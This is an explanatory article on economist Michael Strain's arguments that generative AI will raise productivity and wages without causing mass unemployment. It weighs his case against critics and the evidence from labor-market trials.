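# Michael R. Strain on generative AI, productivity and jobs

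## What has Michael Strain argued about AI and work?

Michael R. Strain is an American labor economist and the director of economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. Since mid-2023 he has argued in columns, a long essay and a statement to the US Senate that generative AI will make workers more productive and raise their incomes. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, code or other content on request. Strain expects the technology to change what many people do at work and to hurt some of them, but not to cause mass unemployment. He also thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will undermine democracy or end the human race.

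The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's biography, *Michael R. Strain*, lists more than 50 scholarly articles in fields including labor markets, macroeconomics and public finance. Strain holds the Paul F. Oreffice chair in political economy at AEI, and is a professor of practice at Georgetown University and a contributing columnist for the *Financial Times*. His writing on AI draws on his 2020 book, *The American Dream Is Not Dead (But Populism Could Kill It)*, which examined how American workers and households had fared over the long run. His policy views are his own, as AEI takes no institutional positions on policy.

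He also sat on the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a study that Congress requested, according to Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon chaired the committee. Its members included David Autor, the MIT economist whose research on new kinds of jobs Strain cites in most of his texts on AI.

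Strain disclosed in spring 2026 that he had "been working with OpenAI," the company that makes ChatGPT, and was "quite impressed" by its commitment to studying how its tools change the economy. The disclosure appears in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, a post that embeds a message he put on X on April 17 of that year. He did not describe the work, say when it began or mention whether the company paid him. OpenAI has a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI and jobs, which is a reason to discount his praise of its research somewhat. His general outlook was in print by June 2023 and has changed little since.

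### The terms of the argument

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If new software lets a claims clerk process twelve files an hour instead of ten, the clerk has become 20 percent more productive. Productivity growth largely determines how fast living standards can rise, because without it, workers can get more goods mainly by working longer. Strain sometimes uses output per worker instead, which tracks output per hour as long as working hours hold steady.

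Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness among people willing and able to work, caused by technology replacing labor. In his Senate statement, *AI Insights Forum*, Strain (2023) defined it more loosely as "job loss due to technological advances", which need not last. He predicts some technological unemployment by that definition, since he expects AI to displace many workers. But he denies that enough of them will stay jobless to raise the unemployment rate. That rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. It can stay flat while discouraged workers stop looking or pay in an occupation falls, so a forecast about unemployment covers only part of what could go wrong for workers.

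The last two terms describe ways of using AI. Automation means using it to do a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means using it to make a worker more productive in the same job. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) gives the example of telephone switchboard operators, whose work machines took over completely. The blogger behind that post, who has run an academic economics journal since the late 1980s, checked many more cited articles once the internet made it unnecessary to walk to the library stacks. This automated the fetching and made the editor more productive. Much of the disagreement about AI and work is over how often a job will survive when some of its tasks are automated.

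### From the first column to the Senate, 2023

Strain (2023) began with *The Inflated Sum of AI Fears*, an opinion column published by Project Syndicate on June 14. He argued that AI will take over many of the tasks people now perform and that the turmoil will be painful for many of them, but that the changes will be for the better on the whole, as they were with electricity and the internet. He described this as "creative destruction", economists' term for the process by which new technology ends some jobs and firms and gives rise to others. He repeated the point that this process "creates as well as destroys" almost word for word in his columns of November 2023, May 2024 and March 2026.

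Most of that first column concerned larger fears than job loss. Strain called it "astonishingly pessimistic" to think AI might wipe out humanity, at a time when nearly half of respondents to a YouGov poll were concerned about that possibility. He based his view mainly on history, crediting technology and the wealth it produced with reducing the share of children who died before the age of five from 43 percent in 1800 to 4 percent in 2017. He added that AI might help to stop a future pandemic, understand volcanoes or deflect an asteroid, and he found these uses more plausible than AI turning nuclear weapons on people. On democracy, he granted in the Senate statement that deepfakes (synthetic images and videos that look real) are a genuine threat, but he expects firms to make good money from tools that expose them, and he expects AI tutors to produce wiser citizens. In *What the AI Pessimists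 Are Missing* (2024), a column that The Edge Malaysia reprinted, he cited an early example of such a tool, Google DeepMind's SynthID, which marks AI-made content with a signature that software can detect but people cannot see. He was more guarded about AI weapons, writing that it was "too early to say" whether they would make the world more dangerous. His historical argument is weaker on extinction than on jobs, because many AI scientists worry that advanced systems might pursue aims of their own, which earlier technologies such as vaccines and power grids could not do. Strain mentions that possibility only briefly and answers it with a list of benefits.

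On November 1, 2023, Strain made the case most flatly at the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which Senate leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues heard from outside experts. He told the senators that generative AI would have a "profound impact" on what workers do, "even though it will not affect unemployment", because more productive workers earn more and spend more, and their spending creates demand for labor. He put no time limit or qualifier on the unemployment claim. Yet he conceded in the same statement that the nature of the disruption is "very hard to predict", because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how quickly businesses will adopt it. These claims are consistent only if the total number of jobless people is much easier to foresee than which jobs will go. Strain thinks it is, and he pointed to five decades of computers, robots and smartphones in which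 the US unemployment rate showed no upward trend.

Twelve days later, Strain added a time limit to his argument in *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off* (2023), written for Project Syndicate. He was responding to Elon Musk, who had just told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would one day make all jobs unnecessary. Strain wrote that the odds of a "jobs apocalypse" were "vanishingly small" for at least the next several decades. His main concern for that period was a shortage of workers. The Congressional Budget Office, the legislature's nonpartisan forecaster, expected the US population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over thirty years, about a third of its pace between 1983 and 2022. In such an economy, people who want jobs should be able to find them.

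Beyond that horizon he was much less sure. He conceded that Musk's prediction becomes harder to rule out the further ahead one looks, and he thought it only "more likely than not" that humanity will never face a world without work. He thought such a world could be good or bad. It might be so abundant that inequality became meaningless, or a small number of people might own the machines and collect all the income. He also wondered whether people who didn't have to do anything would better themselves or become bored.

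### The 2024 texts

In a May 2024 column, Strain extended his argument beyond employment, mainly claiming that a new technology can often solve the problems it creates. For example, ChatGPT lets students cheat, but he expected the same kind of software to catch them. He also repeated his forecast that AI will displace many workers and create goods and services that need human labor to produce.

Strain's longest treatment of the subject, *The Case for AI Optimism* (National Affairs, 2024), came out that summer. It runs to 19 pages and argues that workers have adapted to earlier waves of technology and come out better off. Strain quoted its opening in the American Enterprise Institute's *Todd Young's AI Playbook*, a response to an essay by an Indiana senator, where he explicitly called himself an optimist. The opening treats 2023 as a turning point in history, the first year in which people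 and machines could converse in natural language. Most of Strain's case depends on whether the comparison with earlier technology holds, and the novelty he describes could be a reason to doubt it.

Strain spoke more loosely and more cautiously in *Generative AI's Disruption* (Strain, 2024), a September podcast interview with the economist Michael Klein. He said that forecasters should be "somewhat humble" and called it "an open and important question" whether AI would hollow out one part of the wage scale, as computers had done to jobs with middling pay. He thought accuracy was then a major obstacle for tools like ChatGPT, and described asking it for five articles he had written and receiving five plausible titles, none of them real. He still saw "no reason not to expect" the historical pattern to repeat, with disruption first, then greater wealth and new occupations.

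The National Academies committee published its findings that November, in more careful terms than Strain had used before the Senate while serving on it. AI could strengthen human labor and create valuable new work, according to the National Academy of Sciences' summary of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), but this is "not an inevitable outcome". Like Strain, the committee thinks a growing scarcity of workers makes widespread technological unemployment less likely. It also calls broad forecasts of AI's effect on total labor demand "highly speculative". The committee had alarming forecasts in mind, including a much-cited 2017 projection that put 47 percent of American employment at high risk, but the description applies equally to a forecast of no effect. Much of the difference in tone may be because the committee's ten members had to agree on the wording, while Strain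 writes his columns alone.

### Growth and risk in 2026

In March 2026 Strain shifted from predicting AI's effects to asking what people should want from it. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026), a column for Project Syndicate, he weighs rising living standards against the upheaval that comes with them and favors fast growth, hoping for productivity gains as high as 5 or 6 percent. He discusses harm more than in his earlier columns. He describes the British Industrial Revolution as a time of stagnant or falling wages, crowded cities and disease, and grants that many people in the American Rust Belt would probably have preferred slower progress.

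In the National Review post, which followed within weeks, Strain endorsed a paper by OpenAI's economists. They argue that exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, is a poor guide to job losses when taken alone. They also consider how far an occupation requires a human being and how strongly demand responds to a fall in price. On that basis, they find that 18 percent of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI and 46 percent face no near-term change. They expect about a quarter to be reorganized, and say employment could rise in 12 percent of occupations. Nearly one job in five is a large share for Strain to endorse, given that he is known for playing down job loss. It does not contradict him, because people who lose one job can find another, but his position depends more than it did in 2023 on the claim that they will.

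That February, his AEI colleague James Pethokoukis quoted another of his remarks in *The End of Work?* (Faster, Please!, 2026). Strain asked whether people have a deep desire to contribute to the world, and whether business leaders are willing and able to put the talents of about two in three American adults to good use. If both answers are yes, he concluded, AI will not take every job. Few would dispute the first yes, but the controversy is almost entirely about the second, since those who fear mass unemployment doubt that employers will keep finding human labor worth its price.

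### Two predictions he makes with high confidence

The National Affairs essay separates what Strain thinks he knows from what he thinks nobody can know. He wrote that specific predictions about AI's economic effects cannot be accurate, and that two general ones deserve "a high degree of confidence". He reprinted both in the National Review post two years later, so he evidently still stood by them:

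- AI will be disruptive and will create winners and losers in the labor market, in part by creating entirely new occupations.
- The net effect of AI will be higher productivity, higher wages and higher incomes for workers, who will be better off overall.

The prediction that AI will produce winners and losers is the safer of the two, because almost any important technology does, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate expects AI to be an exception. The prediction about new occupations could be wrong, and it is slow to check because official lists of occupations add new titles only every several years.

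The second prediction could fail because it links three quantities that may not move together. Output per hour could rise without raising wages if the owners of the technology kept most of the gain, a possibility Strain raised for a distant future in his November 2023 column. Because the prediction concerns "net" and "overall" effects, it could also hold even if particular groups suffered heavy losses. He set no date for it, and in his March 2026 column he wrote that average British wages stagnated or declined for at least two decades during early industrialization, and that some economists think typical workers waited several decades more for higher living standards. A few years of good or bad wage growth would therefore not show whether he was right.

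Strain argues in the essay that technological advance need not lead to widespread unemployment, but neither of the two predictions he was most confident in mentions unemployment. Unemployment figures therefore test what he told the Senate in 2023, while the essay's second prediction depends on what happens to productivity and pay.

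## Why does he expect AI to change jobs rather than end them?

Strain thinks people who fear mass unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for humans. He calls this a "zero-sum" view. Strain (2023) answers it most fully in the Senate statement, arguing that new technology lets workers produce more in each hour. That makes them more valuable to firms, which compete harder for them and bid up their wages. With higher incomes, workers buy more goods and services, and businesses need more workers to meet the demand. Technology also brings new and better products to market, which raises demand further.

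Each step rests on an assumption. The insurer whose clerk now processes twelve files an hour instead of ten will want more clerks only if it has more files to process, perhaps because it cuts premiums and attracts customers. The clerk's pay will rise only if other employers want the same skills. If pay doesn't rise, the gain goes to the insurer's owners or customers, and total demand depends on how much of it they spend. Their spending creates jobs only if it goes to things that people make or do. Strain's argument can still hold if the early steps fail in one industry, because a displaced clerk can find work in another, but not if the last step fails across the economy.

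Strain expects most jobs to change rather than disappear because he sees a job as a bundle of tasks, only some of which AI can do. His example in National Review is a retail store manager, who will spend less time on schedules and inventory and more on coaching staff and solving problems. In the podcast with Michael Klein, he said that lawyers could likewise put more effort into strategy and preparing witnesses if AI drafts their research briefs. He added that it is much easier to spot the tasks a machine can take over than to imagine occupations that don't exist yet. This may explain why each new technology causes alarm, but it doesn't show that AI will lead to enough new occupations.

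### Which jobs grow when prices fall

A law firm whose lawyers work twice as fast could take on twice as many cases or employ half as many lawyers. The outcome depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by A and the price falls to 1/A of its old level. If the elasticity is E, customers buy A^E times as much, so the industry needs A^E divided by A, or A^(E − 1), times as many workers.

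For an industry with 100 workers and a productivity gain of 25 percent (A = 1.25), the price falls by 20 percent, with these results:

| Price elasticity | Units sold | Customers' total spending | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 12% | down 11% | 89 |
| 1 | up 25% | unchanged | 100 |
| 2 | up 56% | up 25% | 125 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend 11 percent less on the product, and the industry loses 11 percent of its jobs. But customers can spend the money they save on other things. If those purchases require as much labor per dollar, the lost jobs reappear in other industries, which is how Strain can accept heavy losses in one occupation and still expect no rise in unemployment. This arithmetic overstates employment in the industry because it treats wages as the only cost. If wages are half of the cost, the price falls by only 10 percent, and employment falls by about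 1 percent even at an elasticity of 2.

The OpenAI framework that Strain endorsed in April 2026, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), applies this reasoning to 921 occupations. It combines the response of demand with AI exposure and the need for a human worker. Court reporters, for example, are among the occupations most exposed to AI by some measures, but most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript.

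Richmond used OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 model to estimate the demand response, meaning how much more of an occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10 percent cheaper. Firefighters ranked near the bottom, and graphic designers and software developers near the top. The estimate for teachers was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.72 in a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites. Richmond calls the estimates "structured approximations" and does not offer them as a substitute for causal evidence.

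Sorting occupations by these factors gave the four groups whose shares Strain quoted, and OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) supplies examples of each:

- High automation risk (18 percent of jobs): data entry and telemarketing
- Reorganization (24 percent): law and accounting
- Possible growth (12 percent): tutoring and mental-health counseling, where lower prices could attract many new customers
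- Less immediate change (46 percent): electrical work and roofing

Strain's summary of these results was milder than the original. He wrote that about a quarter of jobs would "reorganize," whereas Richmond says they "may see declining employment," because people are still needed but demand grows too little to keep them all busy. Counting those jobs, 42 percent of jobs are in groups where AI is more likely to reduce employment than to raise it, compared with 12 percent where it may add jobs. (Strain gives the 12 percent as a share of occupations, but it is a share of jobs.) Richmond stresses that none of these figures is a forecast of job losses. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose less in the high-risk group (0.3 percentage points) than among people in jobs with less immediate change (0.6 points).

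Software developers are hard to place in the framework's categories. Strain used them as an example of workers whose numbers could rise as their product gets cheaper. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, gave the same explanation for the resilience of software jobs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. But OpenAI's summary of the framework lists developers among the jobs that will reorganize.

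Richmond also warns that AI might cut costs so far that demand could no longer keep up. The formula above leaves out this risk because it assumes the same elasticity at every price. A company that doubles its software purchases when the price halves may have little use for more after the price has halved several times. The framework also largely omits the feedback from wages and incomes to spending, which is central to Strain's argument. It can help identify which occupations might shrink, but it can't be used to test whether the rest of the economy would make up for the lost jobs.

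### Five decades of computers

Strain's evidence that the whole economy adjusts is that US unemployment has not trended upward during five decades of computing, despite large shifts in employment. As he recounts in a National Affairs essay, manufacturing's share of employment fell from one job in five in 1980 to less than one in ten, and he attributes most of the decline to technology rather than trade. If the amount of work in the economy were fixed, a loss that large would have raised unemployment.

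The same decades give less support to his claim about wages. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe four and a half decades of weak real wage growth among Americans without college degrees, whose real wages fell in some of those decades. Labor's share of national income also fell substantially. People kept finding jobs, but many did not receive the rising pay that Strain's reasoning predicts.

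Strain also often cites a finding about new work, meaning job specialties that did not exist earlier. He told the Senate that 60 percent of the jobs people held in 2018 "had not been invented as of 1940." The number comes from *New Frontiers*, in which Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) made a more cautious claim. They estimated that roughly 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940 to an index that Census Bureau staff use to classify occupations. The staff add a title once it is common and distinct enough, which may be long after someone first did the work. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, although both kinds of worker existed earlier. Strain's November 2023 column for Project Syndicate was closer to the study, referring to "job specialties introduced after 1940," but he returned to the stronger wording in 2024.

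The 60 percent is also an approximation, because the census does not count the workers under each title. Autor and colleagues assume that if 40 percent of an occupation's titles are new, about 40 percent of its workers do new work. The index also cannot measure how much old work disappeared, because the bureau does not systematically remove obsolete titles.

To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed patents that resembled a worker's tasks as automation, and those that resembled what the occupation produces as augmentation. Employment grew and new job titles appeared where augmenting inventions were common. Automating inventions reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. Automation's negative effect on jobs also seems to have grown since 1980, while augmentation's positive effect seems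 not to have, though the researchers caution that they cannot settle this with their measures. Technological progress therefore does not guarantee new work, and AI's effect on jobs depends heavily on what kind of tools companies build with it.

Strain's claim that wealth itself creates occupations is better supported. He imagines explaining Bruce Springsteen's road crew to the economist David Ricardo, whose nineteenth-century society could not have afforded rock bands. Many of the new job titles, such as "tattooer" and "conference planner", also seem to come more from changing tastes and incomes than from any invention. Autor and colleagues also found that new titles appear faster where demand for an occupation's output is rising.

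### The old middle and the "new middle"

Computers and robots were good at following fixed steps, so they replaced office and factory workers whose jobs consisted of routine tasks. Most of those jobs paid middling wages. Strain told the Senate that employment was spread fairly evenly across low-, middle- and high-wage occupations in 1970, but that by the mid-2010s only about a quarter of jobs were in the middle, a change economists call job polarization. He thinks this mostly reflects upward mobility, because the share of households with inflation-adjusted incomes between $35,000 and $100,000 fell mainly as more of them passed $100,000. That is imperfect evidence about jobs, since a household's income also rises when a second adult starts working.

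He adds that a "new middle" is replacing the old one. It includes sales representatives, truck drivers, heating and air-conditioning mechanics, paralegals and chefs, and tends to require somewhat more education and more skill with people. But Autor and colleagues found that after 1980, low-paid personal and health services made up for most of the decline in new middle-skill work for people without a college education, with only a modest rise in new professional jobs. AI may also threaten some of the jobs in Strain's new middle. In the survey *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) names truck drivers and paralegals among the workers who could soon face steep competition from AI.

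### What happened to bank tellers

Bank tellers are a common example of a job that survived automation. When Klein remarked in the podcast that there were more tellers than before the cash machine, Strain agreed that the example was instructive and said banks had moved tellers from handing out cash to serving customers. The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. Banks opened more branches because branches had become cheaper, and each one needed tellers.

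By the time of the podcast, however, the trend had reversed. Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 tellers in 2025, which would be a drop of over 40 percent from the Ford School's figure. The sources evidently count tellers differently, but both comparisons show a decline. The bureau expects 294,500 tellers by 2035, about as many as in 1970.

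Mobile banking reduced the number of bank tellers, which the ATM had not done. Fortune (2026) cites the essayist David Oks, who calls the change "paradigm replacement." An ATM took over one task inside a branch, while a phone gave customers less reason to visit the branch. An AI tool that drafts a lawyer's briefs resembles the ATM, and Strain's reasoning about bundles of tasks fits it well. A service that resolved disputes without a law firm would be more like the phone. The decline in tellers is compatible with his forecast for total employment, but it makes the example less reassuring to people in any particular job.

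### Too few workers

Strain's other reason for calm is demographic and does not depend on what AI can do. Fertility is falling and populations are aging across much of the rich world, and he notes that politics is turning against the immigration that could supply the missing workers. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, also named "labor scarcity" rather than technological unemployment as the main concern, according to The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that US employment will grow by only 3.1 percent between 2024 and 2034 (*Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34*, 2026). Many of the new jobs will be in health care and social assistance, where an older population needs more help and much of the work is physical.

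Slow population growth could offset a good deal of displacement, but only gradually. Strain cites a forecast that the population will grow 0.3 percent a year, down from about 0.9 percent. After a decade, it would be roughly 6 percent smaller than if it had kept growing at the earlier rate. If the workforce followed the same path, AI could remove about that share of jobs without creating a surplus of workers. The actual share would be lower, because a smaller population also buys less. Slow population growth also cannot help much if displacement takes only a few years, or if the displaced workers are accountants and the unfilled jobs are in nursing homes.

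### Whether the gains reach wages

In *Rebalancing AI* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both Nobel laureates in economics at MIT, reject the idea that higher productivity automatically raises pay, which they call the "productivity bandwagon." They argue that employers decide whether to hire based on marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker would add, rather than average output per worker. The two can move in opposite directions. If a supermarket replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant, sales per employee at the checkouts quadruple, but a second attendant would add almost nothing, so the store has no reason to compete for one. Groceries hardly get cheaper, so shoppers have little extra to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation."

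Strain infers that workers become more valuable when they produce more per hour. Acemoglu and colleagues use two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance to show that this does not always follow. One tool gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the repairs, while the other helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. Either might raise output per worker, but the first would make the mechanics' training less valuable. The history is also discouraging. MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?* notes that British textile workers waited almost a century for their incomes to rise. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, new tasks kept pace with automation for much of the twentieth century but have lagged behind since about 1970, especially for people without four-year degrees.

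Strain's best reply to his critics draws partly on their own arguments. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that automation can raise overall employment when it increases productivity substantially, as mass-produced cars did by expanding the oil, steel and roadside retail businesses. Strain expects AI's productivity gains to be large. Acemoglu and colleagues also think AI will more often be effective when it helps workers than when it replaces them, because it is too unreliable to act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. This reason will weaken as AI improves, and they believe companies currently invest too little in collaborative tools. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Acemoglu remains skeptical that the gains will be large, but he is as dismissive as Strain of claims that AI will automate every job.

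### Whether AI could take the new work too

Other critics worry that AI will be too capable for Strain's argument to hold. Tawil reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses. The economist Anton Korinek has argued that if developers build artificial general intelligence, labor might become "optional for the economy." Amodei sells AI and, like OpenAI, has an interest in what people believe about it, but that does not make the argument wrong.

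Earlier machines improved over decades and did one kind of work, so displaced workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. An AI system able to perform most cognitive tasks might also perform the new ones as soon as they appeared. Extra spending would pay for more computing power instead of more employees, and the last step in Strain's argument would fail. The record of new work since 1940 is weak evidence against this possibility, because no machine of that period could have done most of the new jobs when they arose.

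Strain argues that some work requires a person. He writes that courts are unlikely to let a language model hand down criminal sentences, and that some services depend on trust and persuasion that AI is unlikely to provide, "though that may change." His AEI colleague James Pethokoukis goes further in Faster, Please!, suggesting that people value human contact more as they grow richer, and pay for live music and personal trainers even when cheaper substitutes exist. Pethokoukis adds that large firms adopt software slowly because they must review its security, approve budgets and train thousands of employees. These are good reasons to expect that human work will continue and that change will be slower than one would expect from the technology alone, but they are weaker grounds for expecting higher wages, since millions of former office workers competing for jobs in care and personal service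 could hold down pay there.

Strain wrote in reply to Musk that he cannot rule out a jobless world in the distant future, but he is confident that AI will change jobs rather than end them over the next several decades. Amodei's forecast falls entirely within that period, so he and Strain cannot both be right.

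## How much productivity growth does he expect, and how much does he want?

Strain's optimism about pay depends on how much AI raises productivity, and his calm about jobs depends partly on how fast it does so. He forecasts both cautiously but hopes for much more. In December 2023, Pethokoukis asked him whether generative AI should change expectations about long-term growth (*A Quick Q&A with … economist Michael Strain*). Strain called the technology "too powerful to bet against" and expected a measurable effect on productivity. But he thought the effect would take longer than many analysts expected, and he could imagine AI reaching some industries so much sooner than others that national productivity never jumped suddenly.

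Strain appears never to have put a number on this forecast, which makes it hard to prove wrong. The 5 or 6 percent in his March 2026 column for Project Syndicate is a hope. Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, has bet fellow economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth in private business outside farming will average more than 1.8 percent a year in the 2020s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Strain's expectation of gradual change is common. Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80 percent of economists surveyed in spring 2026, and similar shares of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, thought the world at the end of 2030 would look a lot like 2026.

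### What AI assistants do for workers

The best-known field study of generative AI took place in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times, which let them compare agents who had the tool with agents still waiting for it. The assistant made suggestions while agents dealt with customers. Of more than 5,000 agents in the data, about 1,300 received it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Those agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The first version of the paper reported a 34 percent gain for novices and less skilled agents. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The likely reason is that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it.

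Later trials found larger gains, but also losses. Strain's AEI colleague Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, described many of them to a Senate committee in June. Software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company completed about 26 percent more tasks with a coding assistant. In a trial with 137 law students, published in April 2026, AI tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of six legal tasks. But when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave people a complex management problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, those using AI were 19 percent less likely to solve it.

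In one trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. AI made them 19 percent slower, yet afterward they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The sample was small and the tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current software. The programmers' mistake matters more, because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on asking people how much time they save.

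Strain could use several of these trials as evidence that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them, but he has mostly argued from history. The footnotes to his Senate statement (Strain, 2023) cite research on new job titles, a poll and his own earlier work. In the podcast interview, he again relied on the research into new jobs and mentioned no trial of an AI tool.

### Why a faster task may not show up in national figures

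An agent who resolves 15 percent more issues per hour needs 13 percent less time for each one. If a tenth of a country's working hours went to tasks with the same saving, the country could produce its current output with 1.3 percent fewer hours. That is a one-time gain, and if it took ten years to spread, it would add only about 0.13 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Companies also have to use the technology for enough of their work. A study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues found that executives spent only about 1.5 hours a week using AI and that nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. In Denmark, researchers surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to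 employment records. Chatbots were already widespread, but Rinehart reports that they saved an average of only 2.8 percent of working time and had no detectable effect on pay or employment in any of the occupations.

Even heavy use of AI may achieve little if a company doesn't change how it works. In a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, those who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email but as much time as before in meetings. Employees can change how they handle email on their own, but changing how a team coordinates takes a decision by the organization.

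Economists' standard example of this problem is electrification. Before it, a factory had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts, and managers arranged the building around that engine. Electric power made other layouts possible, but manufacturers got the largest gains only after they redesigned their factories. The switch began in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing around 1920, and the transition finished in the 1940s. In the 2023 interview, Strain granted that AI could spread faster, because anyone with Microsoft's or Google's office software already has the infrastructure. He still expected delays, since companies would have to pay for solutions to privacy problems and governments would regulate the technology. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*, wrote in November that companies were still trying to make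 it productive in their operations.

Official statistics can make the delay look even longer. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls this effect the productivity J-curve. When an insurer pays ten people to redesign its claims department around AI, accountants record their wages as a cost but don't count the new design as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later, the redesigned department handles more claims, and the statistics overstate productivity growth because the design was never counted as an investment. With earlier technologies, the statistics could understate growth for well over a decade. This supports Strain's expectation of a slow start, but it also means that many years of disappointing figures could not prove him wrong.

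### Acemoglu's estimate

In a May 2024 column for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu made a forecast for the next ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would take over or speed up by the average cost saving on them. The result is the gain in total factor productivity, which measures output per unit of labor and capital combined. From early trials, including the customer-support study, he estimated that AI cut labor costs by 27 percent on the tasks where firms used it. Because labor is only part of the cost, this reduced total costs by 14.4 percent. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of tasks within the decade:

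0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

That is less than 0.07 percent a year. For comparison, he cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

Acemoglu limited his estimate to existing technologies and improvements to them, and his inputs are now out of date. He used an average labor saving of 27 percent, but in the 2026 legal trial productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent, so the work took 33 to 57 percent less time. In a study of more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States, which Rinehart also describes, adopting AI raised a firm's labor productivity by 4 percent. Rinehart considers this consistent with middling forecasts but not with a boom. The gain went mainly to medium and large firms, and was larger where firms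 spent more on training and software.

But correcting the inputs still leaves the gain far below what Strain hopes for. If AI affected three times as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be about 4 percent over ten years. If labor productivity grew by 5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, output per hour after a decade would be about 40 percent higher than at the slower rate. To have an effect that large, AI would have to transform most of the work in the economy or do something Acemoglu's multiplication leaves out, such as creating valuable new products or speeding up research.

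Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of invention. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity as they spread and then stop adding to growth. Others, like the electric dynamo, add to growth for longer because firms keep finding new ways to organize work around them. A third kind, like the microscope, makes research itself more productive and could permanently raise the growth rate. Rinehart thinks generative AI seems to resemble both the dynamo and the microscope. Growth of 5 or 6 percent over several decades would probably require it to make research much more productive.

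### What growth of 5 or 6 percent would mean

In the March 2026 column, Strain notes that productivity grew by about 3 percent a year at the peak of the 1990s digital boom and by roughly 1.5 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. He gives the doubling times for those two rates, rounded up to whole years. The table adds the rates he hopes for:

| Annual growth | Years for output per hour to double | Output per hour after 30 years (today = 100) |
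|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 46.6 | 156 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 243 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 432 |
| 6% | 11.9 | 574 |

If workers received their share of the gains, productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year would raise the living standards of a person starting work today by about half over thirty years. Growth of 6 percent a year would raise them to almost six times their starting level.

Strain wants citizens and policymakers to consider three questions before they decide how much growth to aim for. They must first choose a goal, which could be to maximize total output, to raise incomes quickly without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment, or to make the worst possible outcome less bad. Strain does not choose between these goals, yet he concludes that the benefits of 5 or 6 percent growth would "clearly outweigh the costs." That conclusion is easiest to defend if the goal is to maximize total output. Someone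 mainly concerned about the worst outcome might prefer 3 percent.

How much growth to want also depends on how much weight to give future generations. Strain observes that, despite the Rust Belt's losses, everyone alive today benefits because earlier generations did not stop electrification and mass production. This is a good reason not to halt technological progress, but a weaker reason to want it as fast as possible, since people today would still have electricity if it had spread more slowly.

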